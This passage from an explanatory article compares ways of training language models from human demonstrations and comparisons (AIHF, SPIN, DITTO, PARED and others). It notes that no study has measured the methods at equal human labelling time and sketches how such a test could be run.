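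One set of experiments used Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters as policies, data from Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, and a public reward model to score the results. AIHF scored higher than the standard sequence, including in tests with 10,000 demonstrations and only 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons, AIHF also had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the standard sequence, DPO and SPIN.

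These experiments don't measure human effort. The 10,000 HH-RLHF "demonstrations" are the preferred responses from existing comparisons, so nobody wrote them as examples. For the Mistral model, the demonstrations came from UltraChat and the comparisons from UltraFeedback, and AI models produced both. The experiments do show that a developer who already has both kinds of data may get more out of them by fitting the reward to both, though this takes more computing.

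### The missing test for language models

Paying people for the same number of hours under each method and comparing the resulting policies would settle the question of effort, but none of the studies of SPIN, DITTO, RARO, PARED and AIHF did this. Stiennon and colleagues described such a test in 2020 and said they could not afford it. DITTO came closest, finding that four demonstrations beat 500 comparisons, but one person supplied the labels and the result does not include the time spent. PARED's lead over supervised fine-tuning with 500 demonstrations involves no human time, because an AI model wrote the demonstrations.

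Robotics has more experiments with people, but still few. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models. Fewer than half tested their method on anyone other than the authors. Simulated labels make it possible to run hundreds of experiments, but they leave out fatigue, the need for instructions and the wait between questions.

A fair test would give every method the same starting model and the same paid hours, including training and checking. At the editor's rates of five minutes for a summary and one for a comparison, 40 hours is enough for 480 summaries, 2,400 comparisons, or 240 summaries and 1,200 comparisons. The test should use the 480 summaries for both supervised fine-tuning and conversion into preference signals, because the two methods need the same writing time and differ only in computing and checks. Judges who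 took no part in the labelling would then compare the policies.

The test should also include editing, since many people now correct a model's draft instead of writing their own. Editing is usually faster, and an hour of it should count towards both kinds of data, because each corrected draft is a demonstration and also forms a comparison with the original.

The methods would need to be compared at more than one number of hours, because the best method may change with the time available. In ten hours, an editor can write 120 summaries or make 600 comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 simulated comparisons were barely better than chance, so an editor with ten hours should probably write summaries. In 400 hours, the editor could write 4,800 summaries or make 24,000 comparisons, and nobody has measured which would produce the better summariser.
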